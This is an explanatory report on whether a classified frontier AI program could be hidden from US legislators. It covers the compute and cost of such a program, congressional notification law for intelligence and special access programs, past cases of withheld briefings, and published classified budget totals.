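# Could a Classified Frontier AI Program Be Hidden from Legislators?

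## What it would mean to hide an AI program from legislators

A classified frontier AI program is a government-directed effort to build, train or run the most capable AI systems of its time, where the government keeps the program's existence, size, purpose or achievements secret. In the United States, Congress controls federal spending and oversees the agencies that would do such work, so keeping a program secret raises the question of which legislators would know about it. Presidents have run spy satellites, stealth aircraft and covert operations that most members of Congress knew little or nothing about. Whether a president, or a prime minister in an allied country, could do the same with frontier AI depends as much on money, buildings, electricity, chips and people as on law. This report does not assume that anyone has tried.

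### What a frontier AI system needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of their time. "General" sets them apart from software with a single job. The same system can write computer code, summarize intercepted messages or look for weak points in a network. Developers create such a system through training. In outline, a computer predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it, measures its error, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions slightly better. Further rounds of training reward the system for completing tasks. The result is a file of weights that fits on a few hard drives. Running the system means loading that file onto chips. Producing one answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but running thousands of copies around the clock takes a great deal.

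Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model they knew of in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10^26, roughly twenty times as many. Training on that scale runs on AI chips, specialized processors that developers install by the tens or hundreds of thousands.

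Electricity determines how large the site can be. A watt measures the rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 10,200 watts, according to Berg and Ho, who add a tenth for cooling and other overhead. One gigawatt can therefore run about 700,000 of those chips at full power. For comparison, New York City uses an average of 5.7 gigawatts over a year.

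Berg and Ho estimated how large a national project could get if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year today. Their estimate was computing power equal to 27 million H100s, a demand of 7.4 gigawatts, and a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, some 500 times the size of Grok 3's. The power figure is the least certain because it assumes that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year and run on average at 40 percent of capacity. Twenty-seven million actual H100s at full load would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho also assumed political support and ample money, and largely did not specify how secret the project would be.

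A classified program could be much smaller. An agency that runs a company's finished model on its own machines, or trains it a little further on secret data, skips the most expensive step. It still needs chips, power and cleared staff, but it might need far less of each, and the equipment might fit in a few rooms. The leading developers employ thousands of people, including researchers, software engineers, data-center technicians and testers, and a secret program on that scale would also need guards and security officers.

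### How Congress pays for secret work

Congress normally funds a federal program through two laws. An authorization creates or continues the program, sets rules for it and often caps its spending. An appropriation lets the agency commit money from the Treasury. The appropriation is essential because the Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one. For defense and intelligence, the armed services and intelligence committees write the authorization bills and the appropriations committees write the spending bills, usually every year.

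Secret programs go through the same two steps, but part of the paperwork is classified. The public bill gives a large total or a bland title, and the committees put the amounts and their instructions in a classified annex to the bill. Members read the annex in a secure room and may not discuss it outside. Every member votes on the bill, including those who have not read the annex.

Some classified programs, called special access programs, limit access more tightly than their secrecy level alone requires. An official cleared for Top Secret material still cannot read about one until its managers add that official's name to a list. Separate statutes determine what the executive branch must report about classified programs, and to which legislators.

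### Four things to hide, and three circles of legislators

Whether a building is secret depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Everyone who drives past an office block beside a ring road knows that it exists. A neighbor can estimate its size by counting floors and parked cars, and the electric utility can estimate it more accurately. Neither knows who the tenant is or what goes on inside, because the lease names a holding company. The landlord may know the tenant's name and line of business but not whether the work is succeeding.

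Suppose next that the tenant moves out and rents two locked floors in the headquarters of a well-known insurance company. The town can see the building and knows whose name is on it, but has no reason to suspect a second occupant. The tenant's presence is now secret, even though nobody has hidden the building or its lights.

Hiding an AI program from legislators could mean hiding its existence, size, purpose or results. Size covers the program's money, chips, electricity and staff. Purpose is what officials want the system for, such as reading intercepted traffic, breaking into foreign networks or designing weapons. Results are what the system can do and what it has done, including any accidents.

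Knowing that an AI program exists reveals less about its purpose than it would for most technologies. An inspector who walks through a uranium enrichment plant can hardly mistake it for something else, but a hall full of AI chips looks the same whether the system being trained is an office assistant or a hacking tool, and one system may well be both. A legislator could tour the site and learn its exact size without learning its purpose.

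Results are even harder to follow, because they may surprise the people running the program. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. It points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that serious dangers could arise during training, before the system is put to use. A committee briefed on a program in March could therefore be badly out of date by September, even if no one had lied to it.

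Her remedy was to require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, an audit team and a risk-monitoring team. Congress would give the board its legal authority, but her plan does not list it as a recipient of these reports.

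Legislators fall into three nested groups. The largest is Congress as a whole, with 435 voting representatives and 100 senators. The second is the oversight committees (intelligence, armed services and appropriations in both chambers), whose members routinely handle the classified annexes. The smallest is a handful of leaders. For the most sensitive intelligence operations, these are the Gang of Eight, made up of the House and Senate party leaders and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. The Defense Department reports its most restricted special access programs, called waived programs, only to the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees.

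Four things and three circles make twelve possible secrets, which are not independent. Nobody can know a program's purpose or results without knowing that it exists, but many people can know only that it exists. A legislator can also learn about a program's size without knowing anything else about it. For example, the member who represents its district may hear from the local utility about a very large new electricity customer and never connect it with a line in the annex. Officials can disclose purpose without size by telling a committee that an agency is "exploring AI for cyber operations" and giving no figure. A leader who learns something in a restricted briefing may not pass it on to colleagues who lack access.

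### Calls for a government AI project

The question has become relevant because influential people have proposed that the US government build frontier AI itself, and have compared the effort to the secret Manhattan Project. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in secure facilities. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China, made a government program its top recommendation. As Berg and Ho quote it, the commission wanted Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to develop AGI and secure it for the United States.

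The commissioners published that recommendation and addressed it to Congress, which would have had to fund the program. Taken literally, it describes a program that every member would know existed. But the comparison to the wartime atomic project suggests a secret one, because most of the members who voted to fund that project did not know what the money was for.

Berg and Ho noted that the Department of Energy repeatedly likened AI to the Manhattan Project in the first half of 2025. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, recounts that President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 that November and called its task comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order, which is public, launched the Genesis Mission, a public Department of Energy program to apply AI to scientific research.

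The same article collects two early objections. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, answered the commissioners that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in March 2025 that a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centers. They meant this as a reason not to race, but an official set on racing anyway could conclude that the bid should be secret. Keeping a program secret from Beijing does not require hiding it from the House Appropriations Committee, but each additional briefing adds people who could leak, and officials have often used that argument to limit how many legislators they inform.

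Later critics have challenged the analogy itself. Adam Tooze, in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a column that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, called the atomic project the epitome of state-run technological policy. He observed that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, working in an economy that has moved research budgets from the public to the private sector. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Tooze's point bears on secrecy because the wartime government built its own sites and hired its own scientists, while a government that wanted frontier AI today would start with companies that already have the chips, staff and models, as well as investors, customers and close press coverage.

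Calls for state control have continued. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that the public cannot leave it in the hands of oligarchs. Such nationalization would be about as visible as a government act can be, although a state-owned company could still do secret work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Official policy has so far stopped well short of any of this. On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The group will coordinate federal AI efforts and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press (2026). Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the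 Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that Clayton's task force has 120 days from 15 October, when its members adopted their charter at their first official meeting. That period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers and set up three committees, which CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists as reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that on 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its contact point with Clayton's group. On 12 November, Clayton's group met again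 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which calls the members "a group of advisers".

All of this is the work of a coordinating task force, not a laboratory. The duties that reporters have described are studies, standards and recommendations, and none of them involves buying chips, operating a data center or training a model. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies with largely secret budgets, and the National Security Agency has a seat in the group. Both would be close at hand if the government ever started a program, but that is not evidence that it has. A clause in the charter deserves more of legislators' attention. It lets Wiles extend the group's life or move its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao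 posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on POLITICO's copy of the document. If she chose an agency that Congress funds through a classified annex, most members would no longer be able to follow work that newspapers now report.

Congress has had little part in any of it. Trump's announcement surprised members, N1 reports, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to the Hindustan Times. Michael's committee is working on ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures. Those warnings would cover results, and they would go to the executive branch. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety tests until Trump revoked it in January 2025. By mid-November 2026 the administration had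 announced no mandatory reporting rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, about six weeks before the group's time runs out.

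## Which legislators must be told, and what the law lets presidents withhold

Federal law sorts secret programs by which agency runs them and how tightly it limits access, and each category has its own list of legislators to inform. An AI program at the National Security Agency (NSA) would fall under different rules than the same program at the Pentagon. Officials choose the category, which can determine whether whole committees or only eight legislators learn of a program.

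### The general duty to inform

The broadest rule, section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*General congressional oversight provisions*), requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The president does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities and any corrective action.

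Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts the same duty on the director of national intelligence and the head of every agency involved. The duty covers activities "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency, including contractors' work. The agency must supply documents that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity.

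Under this second duty, agencies owe the information only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Partly for that reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), officials sometimes notify only a subgroup of members, defined by law and custom. But section 3091 also provides that nothing in the National Security Act authorizes officials to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. Together, the two provisions seem to let officials take care in how they tell the committees, and perhaps delay, but not withhold the information altogether. Presidents have interpreted the provisions as giving them more latitude than that.

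Section 3094 covers money and has no due-regard clause. An agency may spend appropriated funds on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized the spending. By law, "specifically authorized" usually means that a formal budget request identified the activity and its amount, and that Congress both authorized and appropriated the funds. There are two main exceptions. After notifying the committees, the CIA can draw on a contingency reserve, and an agency can move money from another activity to a higher-priority one. No agency may fund an intelligence activity for which Congress denied the money. For an AI program that needs billions of dollars, this rule is harder to avoid than the duty to inform, although a budget request can describe an activity in very general terms.

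### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 governed reports on covert action until 1980. Congress then replaced it with a law that sent the reports only to the two intelligence committees and let the president limit advance notice in extraordinary circumstances (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2019) said that limited notices in an earlier period were oral, often cursory, and given only to committee leaders and one or two senior staff.

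Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets the current rule. A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the US government's role stays hidden. Before one begins, the president must sign a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and complete the finding within 48 hours. The finding must name each agency that takes a significant part, and it cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.

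Normally the president reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. If extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make it essential to limit access, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, plus any other congressional leaders the president chooses. Four of the eight belong to each party, so a president who uses this option cannot tell only political allies. Their titles will swap when control changes in January, but each party will still have four members in the group.

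Even under leaders-only notice, the president must tell every member of the intelligence committees that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all of them or send the eight leaders a new written statement explaining why it remains restricted. The law doesn't limit how many times the president can renew the restriction. The full committees therefore learn that the action exists but may never learn its precise purpose, size or results.

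The section also requires a president who tells nobody beforehand to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. The law sets no number of days, and most of the argument over withholding has been about what that phrase means.

### Special access programs

The Pentagon's main rule, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers programs according to how the department protects them, whatever they do, which suits AI better than a test based on purpose. Each March, the secretary of defense must report on every special access program, with a brief description, milestones, past costs and estimated costs for the next several years. A second report, due each February, must justify each new program and identify existing programs with similar technology or missions. The department may not start such a program until it has notified the defense committees (armed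 services and appropriations in both chambers, with the appropriations subcommittees on defense) and 30 days have passed.

The secretary can waive the requirement to include particular information in the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chairs and ranking members of those committees and subcommittees, at most twelve people. A program with such a waiver is called "waived". The waiver covers the reports but not the notice and 30-day wait, so as the law is written, the committees should still be told before even a waived program begins. The law does not specify how much the notice must contain, and a code name and a sentence might be enough.

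The two yearly reports may no longer be required. An unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, checked on 12 August 2026, still includes both requirements, but a note in the official Code says they ended on 31 December 2021. Congress had set many recurring Pentagon reports to lapse on that date, and a House report reproduced by Wifcon, a website on government contracting, said that excessive reporting could cost more than it was worth. Unless a later law has revived the two reports, the department's firmest legal duty under section 119 is to notify the committees at the start of a program. The committees can still demand figures through the budget, and a 2021 provision in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* forbids the secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified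 programs within their jurisdiction.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons, follows nearly the same rule as the Pentagon. But under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, its administrator can also waive the notice and 30-day wait. Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programs, called controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify Congress before creating one, or a new compartment within one, and requires the director of national intelligence to brief Congress on them at least twice a year.

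| Who runs the program | Who must hear of it | Notice before it starts | Narrowest circle the text allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, as a controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees; four party leaders | Yes, with no set waiting period | No waiver |
| Any agency, as a covert action | Intelligence committees | Yes, normally | Gang of Eight, or nobody for a time |
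| Pentagon, as a special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days | Chairs and ranking members, for details in reports |
| NNSA, as a special access program | Same committees | 30 days, unless waived | Chairs and ranking members |
| Rest of the Energy Department, as a special access program | Party leaders; committees that authorize and fund the department; the main government oversight committee in each chamber | 30 days | Waived details go to the same recipients |
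| White House or another office outside these rules | Four party leaders | 30 days, and a briefing before any spending | No waiver |

Congress added the provision in the last row in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* covers special access programs and "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one set up at the president's direction. If the White House started its own secret AI laboratory, outside the intelligence agencies and the departments with their own rules, the four party leaders would have to be told before it spent any money. No other legislators, including the leaders of the intelligence committees, would have a right to know under that section.

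### Where an AI program would fit

If the NSA trained a frontier model on public text, an agency lawyer could argue that the project was research, or simply a computer purchase, and needed no separate report until analysts used the model on intercepted messages. Training does not gather secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, and model weights do not fit that description.

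That argument is weaker than it looks, because the Code's list of "intelligence activities" is not exhaustive, and an intelligence agency that builds a tool for its own analysts is at least preparing for intelligence work. If the agency protected the model as a controlled access program, it would have to notify the committees whatever the model was for. The more serious gap is that the duty to report plans covers only "significant" anticipated activities, with no threshold in dollars or computing. These sections also set no deadline for telling the committees about a dangerous ability that emerges during training. If the model malfunctioned, officials would have to decide whether that was a "significant intelligence failure", a phrase that fits a missed attack much better than a faulty computer system.

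The rules on covert action fit the use of a model better than its development. Training a model in Virginia does not influence conditions in another country, but using it to spread unattributed propaganda in a foreign election would. The rules also apply when an operation uses cyber capabilities. Development itself could require notice in one case, if a president had already approved a covert action and the CIA wanted to build a model for it. The agency would then have to report any significant new undertaking, and the factors the president must weigh in judging significance include large spending and expanded authority for research or development.

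Different committees could be told about the same model if the Pentagon ran it. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, and a 2018 defense law classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. A military command would therefore usually report its use of a hacking model to the armed services committees, while the CIA's use of the same model would require a finding that goes to the intelligence committees. Members of either group might not learn about both uses.

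Under section 119, the Pentagon must give the committees 30 days' notice before starting a special access program. If managers add a training run to a program that Congress has known about for years, they can argue that they have started nothing new and owe no notice. Intelligence agencies have less room to argue this because their rule also covers new compartments. A program with ordinary classification and no special access controls would fall outside section 119, and the committees would learn of it mainly through the budget. The Pentagon also has an intermediate form of protection, alternative compensatory control measures, with its own 30-day notice requirement. If waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, the secretary may start these measures first but must then tell the committees within ten days.

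At the Energy Department, the disclosure rule would depend on which office ran the program. The department's intelligence office follows the intelligence rules, the NNSA has the broader waiver, and the department's science laboratories follow the rule for ordinary departments. That last rule has the widest list of recipients in the table, so an official who wanted to tell as few legislators as possible would have a reason to place the program in the NNSA, if the work had some connection to nuclear weapons.

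None of these sections requires a company to report. If an agency hires a developer to build a model, the agency must report the work as its own. If the developer builds the model with investors' money and the agency later buys access to it, Congress may learn only of the purchase. Legislators might still learn more from the company's staff. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires secrecy agreements for people outside the government who work on intelligence activities to make clear that the agreements do not bar disclosures to Congress.

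### Warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2006

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk, without the court orders that surveillance law required. The first congressional briefing, on 25 October, was for four people, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. In a 2009 review, the inspectors general of five agencies counted 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007, only 17 of them before *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005.

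The legislators who were briefed could do little with what they learned. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he could not evaluate the program. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. The full committees were first briefed in May 2006, four years and seven months after the program began.

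The law offered weak support for briefing only the Gang of Eight. The statute provides for leaders-only notice of covert action, but this program collected intelligence. In January 2006 Alfred Cumming, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded that if the program was intelligence collection, limiting notice in this way appeared inconsistent with the law. Defenders of the briefings relied on the due-regard clause and on custom. A senator who could not judge a surveillance system without a technician would struggle even more with a briefing on an AI model's abilities.

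### The CIA program disclosed in 2009

On 23 June 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA's director since February, learned of a program that the agency had started in 2001 and never reported to Congress. He ended it and, the next day, briefed both intelligence committees, which together had about three dozen members. Press reports described a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and said that Cheney had told the agency to keep it from Congress. Seven Democrats on the House committee wrote that, by Panetta's account, CIA officials had concealed significant actions from all members of Congress since 2001.

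The agency's defenders replied that the plan had never become fully operational, so there had been nothing significant to report. The same argument could justify not reporting a small AI effort, such as a few dozen researchers testing another company's model on secret data and describing the work as exploratory. It would not work for a frontier training run, because the largest costs come during development, before anyone uses the result.

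In October 2010 Congress tightened the rules by requiring written reports of findings, written reasons for restricting access, the 180-day review and the general description for all committee members. The House had also wanted to take away the president's power to decide whether to limit notice to the Gang of Eight. The Obama administration threatened a veto in July 2009, two weeks after Panetta's disclosure, and the president kept that power.

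### The constitutional dispute

Presidents of both parties have claimed that the Constitution lets them withhold some information even when statutes require disclosure. They base this claim on the president's roles as commander in chief and as the country's representative abroad. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. Supporters of this view argue that Congress therefore cannot force a disclosure that the president believes would get people killed or ruin an operation.

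In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales in November, at the same time as the press. That December the Justice Department advised that the requirement of "timely" notice left the president almost unlimited discretion over when to inform the committees. George H. W. Bush was more accommodating in a 1989 letter, writing that in the rare cases when he gave no prior notice, he expected to inform the committees within a few days. But he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

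Congress replies that it can set conditions on the agencies it funds, because the Constitution gives it control of the Treasury and the power to make rules for the armed forces, and because it created the CIA by statute. Its supporters also cite the 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that presidential power is at its lowest when a president acts against the expressed will of Congress. They cite *Egan* too. That case concerned a Navy laborer's security clearance, and the Court left room for cases where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", as it has in the reporting laws. The courts have never settled which side is right.

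The executive's case for withholding notice is strongest for a short operation already under way, with agents in danger and no time to brief anyone. A frontier AI program would take months or years and need new money, probably more than once. A president could still claim the right to keep it from the committees, but would have to explain why a danger that can justify a few days' delay had lasted through several budgets. The program would also need money that only Congress can provide.

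### When officials break the rules

None of these reporting sections sets a penalty. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully spend more than Congress has appropriated, but no one is known to have been prosecuted under it. Courts have mostly punished officials for giving Congress misleading answers. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, pleaded no contest in 1977 to failing to testify fully about the agency's work in Chile, and was fined $2,000 and given a suspended sentence. After the Iran affair, Elliott Abrams, a State Department official, pleaded guilty in 1991 to withholding information from Congress in his testimony. President Bush pardoned him the following year.

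No one went to prison for the narrow briefings on surveillance or for the CIA's eight years of silence. In 2008 Congress gave the government new authority for much of the surveillance it had conducted without warrants, and granted immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. Legislators' practical remedies are political. They can cut an agency's budget, block nominations, issue subpoenas or, in an extreme case, impeach. A criminal contempt case against an official who defies a subpoena depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

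All of these remedies work only if someone in Congress finds out. Panetta volunteered what he knew, and reporters exposed the surveillance program. If no insider had come forward in either case, most members would have had no sign under the reporting laws that anything was missing.

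## The cost of frontier AI compared with US classified budgets

A frontier AI program hidden from legislators would still need money, and the government publishes a few totals for its secret spending. Whether the program would stand out in those totals depends on what it pays for. A single training run costs about 1 percent or less of the administration's fiscal 2027 request for national and military intelligence. A year of computing at one leading company costs about 30 percent of that request, and four technology companies planned to invest more than five times the request in 2026.

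### What the government publishes

The largest published total is for the National Intelligence Program (NIP), which fully funds the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), as well as the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) funds the Defense Department's intelligence in support of military operations. In 2007, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, Congress required the director of national intelligence to publish the NIP total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, which falls on September 30. The director need not disclose anything else, including how much each agency receives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). No statute requires the Pentagon to publish the MIP total, but it has disclosed totals going back to 2007.

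Both totals for fiscal 2026 came out on 30 October 2026. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the NIP, as ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports, and $30.9 billion for the MIP. Together that is $109.0 billion, nearly 6 percent less than the administration had requested. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the NIP, exactly what it had asked for the year before, and $50.0 billion for the MIP, which is 62 percent more than Congress gave the MIP for 2026. The only explanation in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* is that the total "is aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War". (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.)

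The Pentagon also publishes a yearly list of its research programs and their funding, the R-1. Most programs are named, but secret ones share the label "Classified Programs" and are grouped by stage of development, so a reader can see how far along the work is but not what it is for. The Army's 2027 request, for example, includes $33 million for classified applied research, $81 million for advanced technology and $261 million for prototypes. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows department-wide totals for classified programs of $35.3 billion in 2025, $37.2 billion in 2026 and $58.7 billion requested for 2027. The 2026 figure combines $31.6 billion from the regular spending bills with $5.5 billion from a 2025 reconciliation law, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority outside the yearly appropriations bills.

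A fourth total covers the Air Force and Space Force, including their non-research spending. A table in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts their classified budgets at $54.6 billion in 2026 and $74.3 billion in the 2027 request, a rise of nearly $20 billion. The article's text gives a rise of nearly $9 billion for the two services together, but that figure is for the Air Force alone and leaves out the Space Force's increase of $10.8 billion.

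| Published total, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | 73.3 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| Military Intelligence Program | 27.8 | 30.9 | 50.0 |
| Pentagon research, "Classified Programs" | 35.3 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| Air Force and Space Force, classified | 50.4 | 54.6 | 74.3 |

Some of the money appears in more than one row, so the last column's sum, about $265 billion, is not a meaningful total. The NIP and MIP are separate programs, and the Congressional Research Service adds them together. Of the other two rows, one groups spending by type of work and the other by the service whose accounts hold the money. A research contract for a spy satellite could appear in the NIP, in the Pentagon's classified research and in the Air Force's classified total. In November 2025 the White House budget office directed the military departments to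 pass shares of their own funding to NIP components (OMB, 2025), and the Air Force's 2027 budget includes $52.3 billion that it will hand to other agencies. Nobody outside the government can work out how much the rows overlap.

The table also omits some secret spending. The MIP excludes certain drones and other equipment whose main purpose is not collecting intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*. A model that a military command built to attack networks might be excluded for the same reason. A model that the NNSA built for weapons design would probably fall outside all four rows.

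### The price of one training run

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, is the smallest of the major costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this cost by dividing the run's FLOP by the speed the chips actually reach, which gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly price of renting a chip.

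A training run the size of Grok 3's uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If training reaches 35 percent of that speed, near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume, the run needs about 320 million chip-hours and costs about $640 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15 percent, the low end of their range, it costs $1.5 billion.

Other estimates are similar. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released from its 2024 work, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive known runs up to July 2026, and estimates that the latest cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and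 projected that they would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

All of these estimates assume that the developer rents its chips or uses them for something else afterwards. To finish those 320 million chip-hours in 100 days, a program would need about 134,000 H100s. At the price Berg and Ho used, which works out to about $45,000 of hardware per chip, buying them would cost about $6 billion, not counting buildings or power supply. Renting would cost roughly a tenth as much, but the company renting them out could see how many chips the government was using and for how long.

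A developer also has to pay for the research needed to decide what to train. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, ten times the cost of its final training runs. Most of that money went to experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released. Denain and Wu studied year-long periods at two much smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, an estimated 23 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, an estimated 12 percent of it on final runs. Three companies are a small sample, and the Chinese figures are uncertain.

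A government could spend less on exploration by copying methods already known to work, because it should then need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. An agency could also start from a model with publicly released weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. An agency willing to accept that lag could avoid paying for the main training run.

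Salaries can add a lot to these figures. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI's earlier study put research staff at 29 to 49 percent of development costs, hardware at 47 to 67 percent and energy at 2 to 6 percent. In those proportions, staff would add 40 to nearly 100 percent to computing costs. Leading AI researchers earn far more than civil servants, so a program that employed its own scientists on government pay might spend less on staff, if it could recruit them.

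### A year of a leading laboratory's computing

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend almost $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

A secret program could do frontier research for less than that. Anthropic's total presumably includes the computers that answer paying customers' requests, and an intelligence agency would have far fewer users. OpenAI's $5 billion for research computing in 2024 excludes the computing used to serve customers, but the figure is two years old, and spending in the industry triples or quadruples every year. If OpenAI's research spending had tripled each year since, it would be $45 billion in 2026. That estimate is based on the growth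 of its total spending, and research may have grown more slowly. A program trying to match a leading company's whole research effort would probably need tens of billions of dollars a year, many times the cost of one final training run.

### One gigawatt, with the chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The gigawatt is the power for the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and other overhead. The estimate assumes that a large US cloud company owns the site and fills it with Nvidia GB200 servers, 72 chips to a rack. With the up-front cost spread over the years of use, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60 percent of that. An earlier version of the model, for a site a tenth as large filled with H100 servers, works out to about $1.1 billion a year.

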